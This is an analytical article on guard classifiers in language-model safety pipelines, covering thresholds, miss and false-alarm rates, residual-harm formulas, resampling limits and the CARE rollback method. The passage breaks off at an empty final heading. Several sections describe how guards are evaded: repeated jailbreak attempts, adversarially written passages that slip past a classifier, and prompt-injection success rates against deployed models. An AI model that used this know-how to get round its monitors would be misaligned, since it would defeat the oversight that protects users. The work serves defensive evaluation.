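# Guard models as a single point of failure in detect-and-intervene safety pipelines for language models

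## How a detect-and-intervene pipeline works

A large language model can write harmful text, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails. Most companies that run these models therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is unsafe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which one filter checks prompts before they reach the main model and another checks responses before they reach the user. Each filter needs its own run of the guard model.

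A detect-and-intervene pipeline intervenes only after a guard model raises a flag. The system may then block the response, have the model rewrite it, steer the wording, or pass the request to a different model. Anything the guard fails to flag reaches the user unless another safeguard stops it.

### One request, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a user types, "How do I get into a locked car?" The question could come from an owner who left the keys inside or from a thief.

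Some pipelines check the prompt before it reaches the main model. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the guard gives the prompt a safety score, and the system forwards the prompt to the main model only if the score is acceptable. Otherwise, the user gets a fixed fallback message. Other pipelines check only the main model's answer.

If the prompt goes through, the main model starts to write its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and the model picks each one based on all the text before it. Most chat products stream the answer, so the user sees each token almost as soon as the model produces it. An answer about locked cars might open with two harmless paragraphs on roadside assistance and only then turn to defeating the lock.

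The guard now reads the response, or as much of it as exists, usually together with the prompt. Its output is a score, and the system compares that score with a threshold. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the rule in a form that fits most guards. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the text so far and *η* for the threshold, the guard raises a flag when

*p*(unsafe | *x*, *y*) ≥ *η*

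and otherwise lets the text go. The left-hand side is the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe". After a flag the system intervenes, and without one it delivers the text as the model wrote it. Nothing of the guard's uncertainty survives this comparison. A score just under the threshold has the same effect as a score of zero.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A guard can miss a harmful item by passing it as safe, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guard passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The invented counts below are for a guard that reads 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful.

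| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 297 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 5% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the lowest stops 35 more harmful responses and interrupts 891 more harmless ones. Because harmless traffic is so much larger, most flags are wrong at every setting in the table, from 99 out of 159 at the highest threshold to 990 out of 1,085 at the lowest. A false alarm that ends in a flat refusal leaves the user without an answer, while one that leads to a slightly more careful rewrite does much less harm, so an operator with a mild intervention can use a lower threshold.

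Guards differ considerably on this trade-off. Yu and colleagues tested several on BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe responses, by running each guard on the responses sentence by sentence. WildGuard flagged 92.6% of the unsafe responses within six sentences, but also flagged 23.8% of the safe ones at some point. Llama Guard 4 caught 78.8% of the unsafe responses and flagged 6.4% of the safe ones. The team's own guard, SentGuard, caught 93.2% of the unsafe responses and flagged 7.9% of the safe ones. Changing a guard's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better guard.

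Both error rates also depend on whose rules define "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which works like a threshold with two settings. The team scored both modes by F1, a figure out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items flagged. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with strict labels, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, the same model scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A miss rate therefore means little unless the policy behind it is known.

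Some operators have no threshold to adjust. Mozilla.ai's software for running Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of hazard categories but no score, according to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*. The page lists false alarm rates of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, two test sets containing harmless prompts that look dangerous. An operator who finds 12.6% too high would have to change the guard or how the system uses its verdicts.

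### What the guard sees, when it looks, and what follows

The locked-car question alone does not show whether anything harmful is going on. If a guard that checks only the prompt blocks it, the owner is turned away along with the thief. A guard that checks the response can distinguish "call a locksmith" from instructions for defeating the lock. The Qwen team found that public test sets label borderline prompts differently. Some take a "trust-but-verify" approach and treat these prompts as safe, assuming the model will answer them safely, while others take a "prevent-at-source" approach and label them unsafe. Checking the prompt does save time, because the system can block a request before generating a response it would have to discard.

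Many pipelines check both prompts and responses, and they can apply a different standard to each. *PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba, has separate thresholds for the two, and different thresholds for conversations that include images.

A guard that waits for the complete response has the most information, but in a streaming product the user has already read the text by the time the verdict arrives, so blocking it achieves little. The system could hold back the whole response until the guard has finished, but the user would then wait a long time for the first word. A streaming guard instead judges the response while the model is still writing. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which the guard labels each new token safe or unsafe and the system continues or blocks accordingly. Because the guard cannot see what comes next, it sometimes blocks a sentence that names a dangerous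 method in order to warn against it, and sometimes allows a harmless opening that leads to harmful content.

Between these extremes, a system can hold back only the most recent tokens in a buffer, where it can still change them. Yu and colleagues fill the buffer one sentence at a time. The guard checks each finished sentence while the main model writes the next one. The user sees only sentences that have passed, and should notice little apart from the delay before the first one. But the buffer protects only the text still in it, so if a response becomes recognisably harmful in its fifth sentence, the user has already seen the first four.

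Pipelines differ just as much in what they do after a flag. *PGuard* leaves the choice to the application, which can report the flagged content, interrupt the response or steer the model as it continues. Reporting alone doesn't protect anyone in the current conversation, though it may help the operator find an abusive account later. Blocking is the easiest to make reliable. Rewriting and steering are meant to keep the useful part of an answer, but they can fail because the second attempt may be as harmful as the first.

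### From filters on finished text to guards that act during generation

Automatic filters for harmful text are older than chatbots. Websites ran them on comments and posts that people had already finished writing. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's classifier of this kind, which covered sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment.

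Operators of early chatbots could reuse such tools, but *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons they were a poor fit. The tools did not separate the risk in a user's request from the risk in an AI's answer. Each enforced one fixed policy and was available only through an online service, so operators could not retrain it for a particular use. The tools also ran on small models that were worse at interpreting language than the chatbots they were supposed to check.

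Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a classifier, using data from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. For each check, Llama Guard receives a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI's. Developers can change the policy by editing the list, without retraining the model. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and the probability it assigns to that first token serves as the score. Meta published the weights so that anyone could run or adapt the model.

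Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On prompts from their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.764. Much of that lead came from the choice of test, since Llama Guard was trained on the same policy used to label the test set. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.856. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard had the highest score, but it was only 0.626. The team also warned that nearly all the training data was in English and that the guard, as a language model, might be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the material being reviewed changes the verdict.

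For some years, later open guards judged only complete responses. To remove this limitation, the Qwen team introduced a version in 2025 that classifies every token as it appears. Yu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method followed in 2026. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast whether the likely continuation of a partial response will be harmful, so that the system can act before the harmful part is written. *PGuard* (November 2026) attaches a small classifier to the main model instead of using a separate language model. The classifier reads the main model's internal signals during generation, which added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. With a smaller main model, its average F1 on prompts was 0.836 out of 1, close to that of dedicated guards but not above it.

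### When a guard is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone is enough to make the whole system fail. The term comes from reliability engineering. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a single failure point as the failure of an item that would make the system fail and that "is not compensated for by redundancy or alternative operational procedure". That standard did not apply to software, but NASA (2018) uses a broader definition in which the element may be hardware, software or a human.

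Whether a guard meets that definition depends on what else stands between the user and a harmful response. Usually the main model has at least been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the guard passes the locked-car question and the model replies with a locksmith's number, the guard may have made an error, but it caused no harm. This second safeguard is strong for plainly worded requests. The Qwen team had to get unsafe responses for its training data from models without safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produced any.

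Jailbreaks weaken the main model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful response past a system's safeguards, and models produce harmful responses to jailbreaks far more often than to plain harmful requests. The Qwen team tested its small model Qwen3-4B on WildJailbreak, a test set made up mostly of disguised harmful prompts. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model responded safely 47.5% of the time according to one automated judge and 64.7% according to another. In a pipeline with one guard and no further checks, the guard would have been a single point of failure for the remaining prompts. The term fits badly where the model would have refused anyway. The two safeguards may also fail together, since a disguise that gets past the main model may also get past a guard built from a similar model.

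The intervention has no backup if the guard misses a harmful response. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, a system that deletes and rewrites flagged text, acknowledge that their whole procedure depends on the guard's signal, and that an attack that defeats the guard keeps the intervention from running. Even a rewriting method that repaired every response it received would leave the ones the guard missed unchanged.

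## How the guard's error rates limit the safety of the whole system

How much harm a detect-and-intervene pipeline lets through depends on four rates. Before any filtering, the main model writes a harmful response to a share *h* of requests. The guard examines a share *c* of those responses (its coverage) and misses a share *m* of the ones it examines. After a correct flag, the intervention fails with probability *s*.

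### The residual harmful rate

The pipeline stops a harmful response only if the guard examines it, the guard flags it and the intervention then works. The probability of all three is *c*(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*). In every other case the harmful response reaches the user, so the residual harmful rate *R*, as a share of all requests, is

*R* = *h*[1 − *c*(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)]

With full coverage (*c* = 1) and a perfect intervention (*s* = 0), this simplifies to *R* = *hm*. *R* can then fall further only if the guard misses a smaller share of harmful text or the main model writes harmful text less often.

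The formula does not assume that the three steps fail independently, because each rate applies only to the items that came through the step before. This also makes the rates hard to measure. *m* is the miss rate on the harmful responses that this main model actually gives, after its own refusals have removed the easy cases. A miss rate from a public test set may be much lower.

In this example, a service handles 1,000,000 requests with *h* = 0.1%, so the main model writes 1,000 harmful responses. The guard checks all 1,000 and misses 5%, and the intervention fails on 2% of the responses it receives. The first row below gives the result, and each later row changes one rate.

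| Setting | Never examined | Missed by the guard | Flagged, but intervention fails | Harmful responses delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 100%, *m* = 5%, *s* = 2% | 0 | 50 | 19 | 69 |
| Perfect intervention (*s* = 0) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Miss rate halved (*m* = 2.5%) | 0 | 25 | 19.5 | 44.5 |
| Coverage of 98% | 20 | 49 | 18.6 | 87.6 |

Halving the guard's miss rate prevents more harmful responses than perfecting the intervention. A coverage gap of two percentage points adds about as many harmful responses as a perfect intervention would remove, and a routing mistake can cause such a gap however good the guard is.

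The guard matters most here because its 5% miss rate is larger than the intervention's 2% failure rate. A change of one percentage point in coverage, the miss rate or the intervention's failure rate shifts the total by between 9 and 10 harmful responses. If the intervention failed 30% of the time, this service would gain much less from a better guard than from a better intervention.

The weakest part can differ even between similar systems. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studies harmful prompts in six languages with little text on the web, including Swahili and Khmer. Chat models refuse these prompts much less often than the same prompts in English. The paper tests a system that uses a small classifier trained on the main model's internal activations. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds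 a fixed vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful prompts across three models to 67.2%.

The team then sorted the harmful prompts that the models still answered by cause. With Gemma-2-9B, 94% were classifier misses. With Qwen2.5-7B, 68% were prompts that the classifier had flagged but the model answered anyway. Llama-3.1-8B's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. Better detection would prevent most of Gemma's failures but only a minority of Qwen's. Misses were also unusually harmful in this design because the system removes the same vector from every prompt that the classifier labels harmless, which can remove whatever tendency the model had to refuse a missed prompt.

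*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) formalizes the same division for a guard whose verdict goes to the main model as advice. The guard has a recall of at least 1 − *α*, and the model follows the advice with probability 1 − *β*. Here *α* corresponds to *m* and *β* to *s*.

Safety tests usually report something like *m* and leave out *h*. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Two categories of harm with the same failure rate can then differ greatly in practice. They also found that only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity. *R* also ignores severity, since it counts a crude insult and a recipe for a nerve agent as one harmful response each. An operator can address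 this by computing *R* separately for each kind of harm.

### Rare harm and the share of correct flags

Suppose the guard in this service has a false alarm rate *f* of 0.5%, far below the rates SentGuard reports for the guards it tested on BeaverTails. The guard flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful responses and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 16% of its 5,945 flags are correct.

With full coverage, the share of correct flags is

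*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

and it falls steeply as harm becomes rarer, with no change in the guard itself:

| Share of responses that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 8% | 94% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 2% |

The top row of the table corresponds to a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, and a consumer chat service will usually be much nearer the bottom. People who know that a detector is accurate tend to trust its flags without asking how rare the thing it detects is, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical behaviour, corrects for this by reporting the share of correct flags at an assumed 8% prevalence. It counts a monitor as informative if at least 70% of its flags are correct and it misses no more than 25% of the unethical cases.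 The guard in the table would easily meet that standard, but five out of six of its flags in the chat service would still be wrong. The 8% is itself a stand-in based on the rate of malicious user requests, because no good figure exists for how often models misbehave.

If the guard missed nothing, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 16.0% to 16.7%. Cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

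If the service refuses every flagged answer, it blocks 4,995 harmless answers to stop 950 harmful ones, so the operator has little room to lower the threshold. If a human reviews every flagged answer instead, the reviewer spends most of the day on harmless text.

Checking a response repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the probability that it raises an alarm at *any* step of a safe response. If a guard checked 20 sentences with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each, it would interrupt 9.5% of harmless responses. The values of *m* and *f* used to calculate *R* and the share of correct flags must therefore be rates per response, not per check.

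An operator can accept a very high false alarm rate if the intervention is mild enough. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They set a very low threshold for rejection. On a test set of about 100,000 passages, the final classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 that contained an injury, but it flagged 24.5% of the harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags were wrong. Human raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the system drew another continuation after each flag.

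### Resampling until the guard approves

Even if the system resamples until the guard approves a draft, unsafe output can still reach the user, because the same guard judges each new draft and tends to miss the same kinds of unsafe output.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, each draft is harmful with probability *p*. A draft is harmful and approved with probability *pm*, and harmless and approved with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). In every other case the system discards it and draws again. Among the responses that the guard approves, the harmful share is therefore

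*pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The number of retries does not appear in this expression. An approved fifth draft is as likely to be harmful as an approved first draft, provided that *p* stays the same. With *m* = 5% and *f* = 0.5%, the values are:

| Chance that a draft is harmful (*p*) | Harmful share of approved responses | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
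| 50% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 31% | 6.9 |
| 99% | 83% | 16.8 |

The method works very well for ordinary prompts but badly for prompts that nearly always make the main model produce harmful text, as successful jailbreaks do. Harmless drafts are then so rare that the guard often passes a harmful draft by mistake before a harmless one appears.

With resampling, *s*, the chance that the intervention ends in a harmful response, equals the harmful share in the table, because the process starts again after each flag. The calculation for the service above used *s* = 2%. If the service's 1,000 harmful first drafts all came from prompts with *p* = 90%, *s* would be 31% and about 346 harmful responses would get through, compared with 50 if the system refused after every flag. A better guard would reduce the number that get through by missing fewer harmful first drafts and approving fewer harmful replacements.

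An operator can cap the number of drafts and refuse when none passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for capped resampling. The corresponding formula for harmful responses multiplies the share above by the probability that the guard approves any draft within the cap. At *p* = 90% and a cap of one draft, 4.5% of requests receive a harmful response and 14% receive an answer of any kind. With five drafts the figures are 17% and 54%, and with twenty they are 30% and 96%. Raising the cap therefore increases helpful and harmful responses in the same proportion.

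This ceiling became widely discussed through work on computer code, where researchers had hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) checked whether the programs that passed were correct. It used the original tests from two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the filter, then ran the programs that passed through much larger sets of tests. A wrong program that passes the original tests corresponds to a harmful response that a guard misses. (Researchers call these filters verifiers and call such a program a false positive, but for a guard, a false positive is a false alarm.) Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed, and in many cases unlimited retries could not bring a weaker model up to the accuracy of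 a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that retries can make results worse. They scored a correct program as a gain of 1 and an accepted wrong program as a loss, treated computing as free, and looked for the best limit on attempts. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four language models they plotted. In their theoretical model, with a loss of 10, the best policy for almost every language model was not to attempt the task.

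The harmful share can rise with the number of retries when *p* varies between tasks. The expression above gives a constant share because it covers one prompt with a fixed *p*. The theoretical model has two kinds of task. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that each attempt is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so about 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. If the tests reject two attempts, the task is hard with probability 97%, and 58% of the programs accepted on the third attempt are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-marked answers that a verifier had accepted, the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed for acceptance. Language models that re-marked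 the answers underestimated the errors.

If the guard in a chat service has rejected two drafts of a reply, the main model probably tends to write harmful text for that prompt, so an approval of the third draft deserves less trust than an approval of the first. Refusing after a few flags is safer than generating more drafts.

The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues cover only code, and their filter never rejected a correct program, whereas a real guard sometimes blocks harmless text. They argue that the ceiling applies in any field where the filter sometimes accepts bad answers, and their derivation supports this. Weak models often write wrong programs, but the ceiling matters for safety-trained chat models mostly when prompts are designed to elicit harmful text, because these models rarely produce it otherwise.

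*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later made the limit more exact. It proved that the accuracy of resampling equals the filter's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, and depends on nothing else about how the filter works. It also proved that small trials generally do not reveal the ceiling. Two filters can perform equally well at a lenient threshold, where the system needs few drafts, and then diverge at a strict one. Lenient filtering only has to remove the worst-looking drafts, so its results carry little information about whether the highest-scoring drafts are good, which is what strict filtering depends on. An operator who tests a guard with one or two retries therefore cannot safely assume that the trend will continue with more retries.

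Guard errors remain a problem even when the guard checks the text more often during generation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that small errors in a filter for unfinished text can grow as the model writes, until standard methods fail badly.

### Repeated attempts by the same user

A user can also resample from the outside by sending a request again after a refusal. Suppose that the main model complies every time, that the system refuses after each flag, and that the guard misses each attempt independently with probability *m*. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is then

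1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

Even a low miss rate per message gives limited protection against a user who can keep trying. If a guard misses 5% of harmful messages, a user who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Halving the miss rate to 2.5% lowers that chance to 40%, but the user can bring it back to about 64% by making twice as many attempts.

The figure of 64% is a reference point, because real attempts are not independent. A guard that misses 5% of harmful items might miss each item at random one time in twenty, or it might miss the same 5% every time and always catch the rest. In the second case, repeating a request word for word doesn't change the result, so the share of requests that get through stays at 5% after any number of tries. Most guards fall somewhere between. If half of all requests had no chance of getting through and the other half had a 10% chance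 per try, the average miss rate would still be 5%, but only 44% of requests would get through within 20 tries. As long as each request's chance stays fixed from one try to the next, differences between requests can only lower the share that gets through below the figure for independent attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts against several leading models, using 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the success rate rose with the number of attempts as it would if the attempts were independent. The average over all prompts usually rose more slowly, because a few prompts had such a small chance of success per attempt that they kept failing for a very long time. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average rose faster because every prompt eventually worked.

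Iyengar found the same clustering of errors in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in one test set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten tries, but the real figure was 61%. Checkers' errors cluster too. In another test set, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so a second guard may miss many of the same cases as the first.

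In tests of whole systems, repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that the Anthropic model was to read. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The formula is therefore close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk at a hundred, although the measured rate there is still high.

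The setting can matter more than the number of tries. VentureBeat reports that the same kind of attack on the later Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates cover models and their safeguards together, so they don't isolate a guard's miss rate, but they do show that the result of one attempt is a poor guide to the risk from persistent attackers.

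### Why an adversary moves the miss rate

The value of *m* depends on the traffic as well as the guard, and an adversary chooses part of that traffic. The calculations so far treat *m* as a fixed property of the guard alone. Someone who gets a refusal can change the next attempt, keeping the changes that seem to help and dropping the rest. The chance of success then rises from one try to the next, so the figure calculated for independent attempts is no longer an upper limit.

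The story classifier by Ziegler and colleagues missed 2 in 2,447 ordinary passages, or less than 0.1%. The team then paid contractors to write passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier. Against the first version, this took a contractor 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. After three rounds of retraining on such passages, the times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. The miss rate on ordinary passages stayed about the same, so testing on those alone could not have revealed either the weakness or the improvement. These results somewhat exaggerate the contrast between ordinary and adversarial passages, because the attack tool accepted passages with a score below 5%, while the ordinary test used a much stricter threshold of about 0.18%.

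The miss rate can also change without an adversary. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from 17 models passed the original HumanEval tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Strong models write fewer wrong programs, but their wrong programs are more convincing. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that passing programs are more often wrong when they come from weaker models, because weaker models write many more wrong programs. For filters that give a score, Iyengar found that most of the difference between models disappeared after resetting the threshold for each model. If guards behave the same way, an operator who upgrades the main model without changing the guard may raise *m* without noticing, and should measure it again.

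A small amount of adversarial traffic can account for most of the harmful responses that get past the guard. Suppose that ordinary users prompt 900 of the service's 1,000 harmful responses and skilled attackers prompt the other 100. If the guard misses 5% of the first group and 60% of the second, 45 harmful responses reach ordinary users and 60 reach attackers, even if the intervention works on every response the guard flags. The overall miss rate is 10.5%, about double the rate found in ordinary testing, and most of the missed responses go to attackers, who are the most likely to use them.

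## CARE: rolling back and rewriting text that a guard flags

Hu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong presented CARE at NeurIPS 2025. When the guard flags a response that the model is still writing, CARE deletes the last few dozen tokens and has the model rewrite that passage in a way meant to be safer.

### The buffer, the check and the rollback

CARE keeps the most recent *b* tokens in a buffer that the user cannot see. Each new token pushes the oldest one out of the buffer and onto the user's screen. After every *b*/2 new tokens, the guard reads the user's question and everything the model has written so far, including the buffer, and returns yes or no.

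The main experiment used a buffer of 40 tokens, so the guard ran every 20 tokens. Suppose the model has written 100 tokens. The user can see tokens 1 to 60, and the buffer holds tokens 61 to 100, each of which goes through two checks before release. If the guard flags the text, CARE deletes tokens 61 to 100 and returns the model to its state after token 60. This also removes the intermediate results the model stored for the deleted tokens, which would otherwise keep influencing what it writes. The model then fills the buffer with 40 new tokens, and the guard checks again.

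This repeats until the guard approves the text or the system has made *N* attempts, five in the main experiment. Hu and colleagues explain in an appendix that the system continues generating when the attempts run out, so the user receives text that the guard has just flagged. They suggest a refusal at that point as future work. An operator could easily add one, but more questions would then go unanswered.

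### Three ways to steer the new text

The simplest option after a rollback is to have the model generate the passage again with the same settings. Hu and colleagues used this plain resampling as the baseline for three interventions that steer the new text in a safer direction.

Contrastive decoding uses a second, deliberately unsafe model. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a numerical score, and contrastive decoding subtracts the unsafe model's scores from the main model's. For a candidate token *t*,

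*l*′(*t*) = *l*(*t*) − *α* *u*(*t*)

where *l* is the main model's score, *u* is the unsafe model's score and *α* sets the strength. The unsafe model was an "uncensored" version of the main one, with instructions to obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits. Tokens that it strongly favours become less likely. Unfortunately, it also favours the ordinary words that any fluent sentence needs. When the team applied contrastive decoding at full strength to every token of every response, without a guard, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score fell to 0.01 out of 100. This is the main argument for waiting until a guard raises a flag.

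Reward-guided decoding relies on the guard to help choose each token. It appends each of the ten most likely next tokens separately to the text so far, and the guard scores each result for safety. The system then multiplies that score by a strength *β* and adds it to the main model's score for the token.

Introspection, the team's own method, changes the text that the model continues from and leaves the scores alone. CARE gives the model the user's question and the flagged draft, and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism that begins "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism goes into the empty buffer. If it is shorter than *b* tokens, the model continues from it until the buffer is full, and if it is longer, CARE cuts it off at *b* tokens.

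The apology stays in the answer. In one published example, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The model starts to list methods, breaks off in the middle of one to apologise, then gives advice on making walkways *less* slippery. In another, a user wants to find out where a girl they like lives, and the answer contains three separate apologies. Hu and colleagues describe the rollback as invisible to the user. The user doesn't see the deleted tokens, but does see the apologies.

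### Results on BeaverTails

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the main model and took its questions from BeaverTails. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drew them from earlier collections of questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The questions average 13.6 words, and those in CARE's examples are undisguised requests. The harmful rates below were therefore measured on provocative questions and would be much lower on ordinary traffic.

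Hu and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, but every harmful rate in their tables matches a whole number of responses out of 3,021, the size of the BeaverTails test set according to *Granite Guardian* (2024). If they used 3,021 questions, the unmodified model gave 371 harmful responses.

| What happens after a flag | Harmful responses | Quality | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
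| Reward-guided decoding (*β* = 10) | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Contrastive decoding (*α* = 1) | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Fixed apology, no self-criticism | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Self-criticism, no fixed opening | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Plain resampling removed only 67 of the 371 harmful responses, even with five attempts at each, while introspection removed 234. Much of introspection's effect came from its opening apology alone. When CARE inserted only those words and let the model continue, the harmful rate fell to 6.09%. Opening with "wait" instead gave 4.44%, so the exact words mattered little. A model tends to finish a half-written harmful answer if it resumes from one, but starting with an apology tends to lead it to something safer.

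Introspection and full-strength contrastive decoding were equally safe, as the gap between 4.53% and 4.57% is a single response. Introspection's advantage was in quality. To measure quality, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same questions and then judge which of the two answers was better, with a score of 50 meaning an overall tie. Surprisingly, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58 against GPT-4o, even with GPT-4o as the judge. The judging instructions mention helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity but not safety, so the judge may have rated full answers above cautious ones. Some of the quality that introspection appears to lose may therefore be harmful detail.

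### One classifier as both guard and judge

Hu and colleagues used the same model as the guard and as the judge of whether a response was harmful. The model, HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls, is a 13-billion-parameter classifier released with HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. The main text of their paper describes the guard only as a state-of-the-art safety classifier, but the appendices on reward-guided decoding and on hardware show which model it was.

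If the guard misses a harmful response at every check, the same classifier will normally pass the finished response too, and the experiment will count it as safe. In the formula for the residual harmful rate, the results therefore give information about *s*, the failure rate of the intervention, but not about *m*, the guard's miss rate. If the guard's count is right, introspection failed on about 37% of the responses that would otherwise have been harmful, and plain resampling failed on about 82%. The published rates exclude any harmful responses that the guard never detected.

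Two tests of the classifier found very different rates of missed harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the classifier's labels with human labels on 596 responses and found that it missed only 2.6% of the harmful ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) used 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave under attack. People judged 48 of these harmful, and the classifier missed 21 of the 48, or 44%.

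Neither test used CARE's responses, but the two rates suggest a range. If all of the guard's flags on the unmodified model were correct, 12.28% of responses were harmful and flagged. With a miss rate of 2.6%, another 0.3% of responses would be harmful but not flagged, which would hardly affect the results. With a miss rate of 44%, another 9.6% would be, about twice the 4.53% that introspection left.

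The classifier also flags harmless text. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), it agreed with experts on 78.3% of 300 examples and flagged 26.8% of the harmless ones. Many of these false alarms were on innocent questions that only look dangerous. BeaverTails probably contains similar cases, so some of the 371 "harmful" responses may have been acceptable. If so, part of CARE's measured success came from rewriting text that didn't need to be changed.

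Repeated rewriting adds a further bias. Like any resampling, CARE's retries can end on a harmful draft that the guard approves by mistake, and the scoring then usually counts it as safe. Reward-guided decoding goes further by steering each token towards a high score from the same model that grades the result. Scoring with a second judge would have shown how much this bias affects the results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* later tested CARE with a different guard and used two outside judges, which rated 85.7% and 95.7% of the same model's responses safe.

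### Why a larger buffer helped more than extra retries

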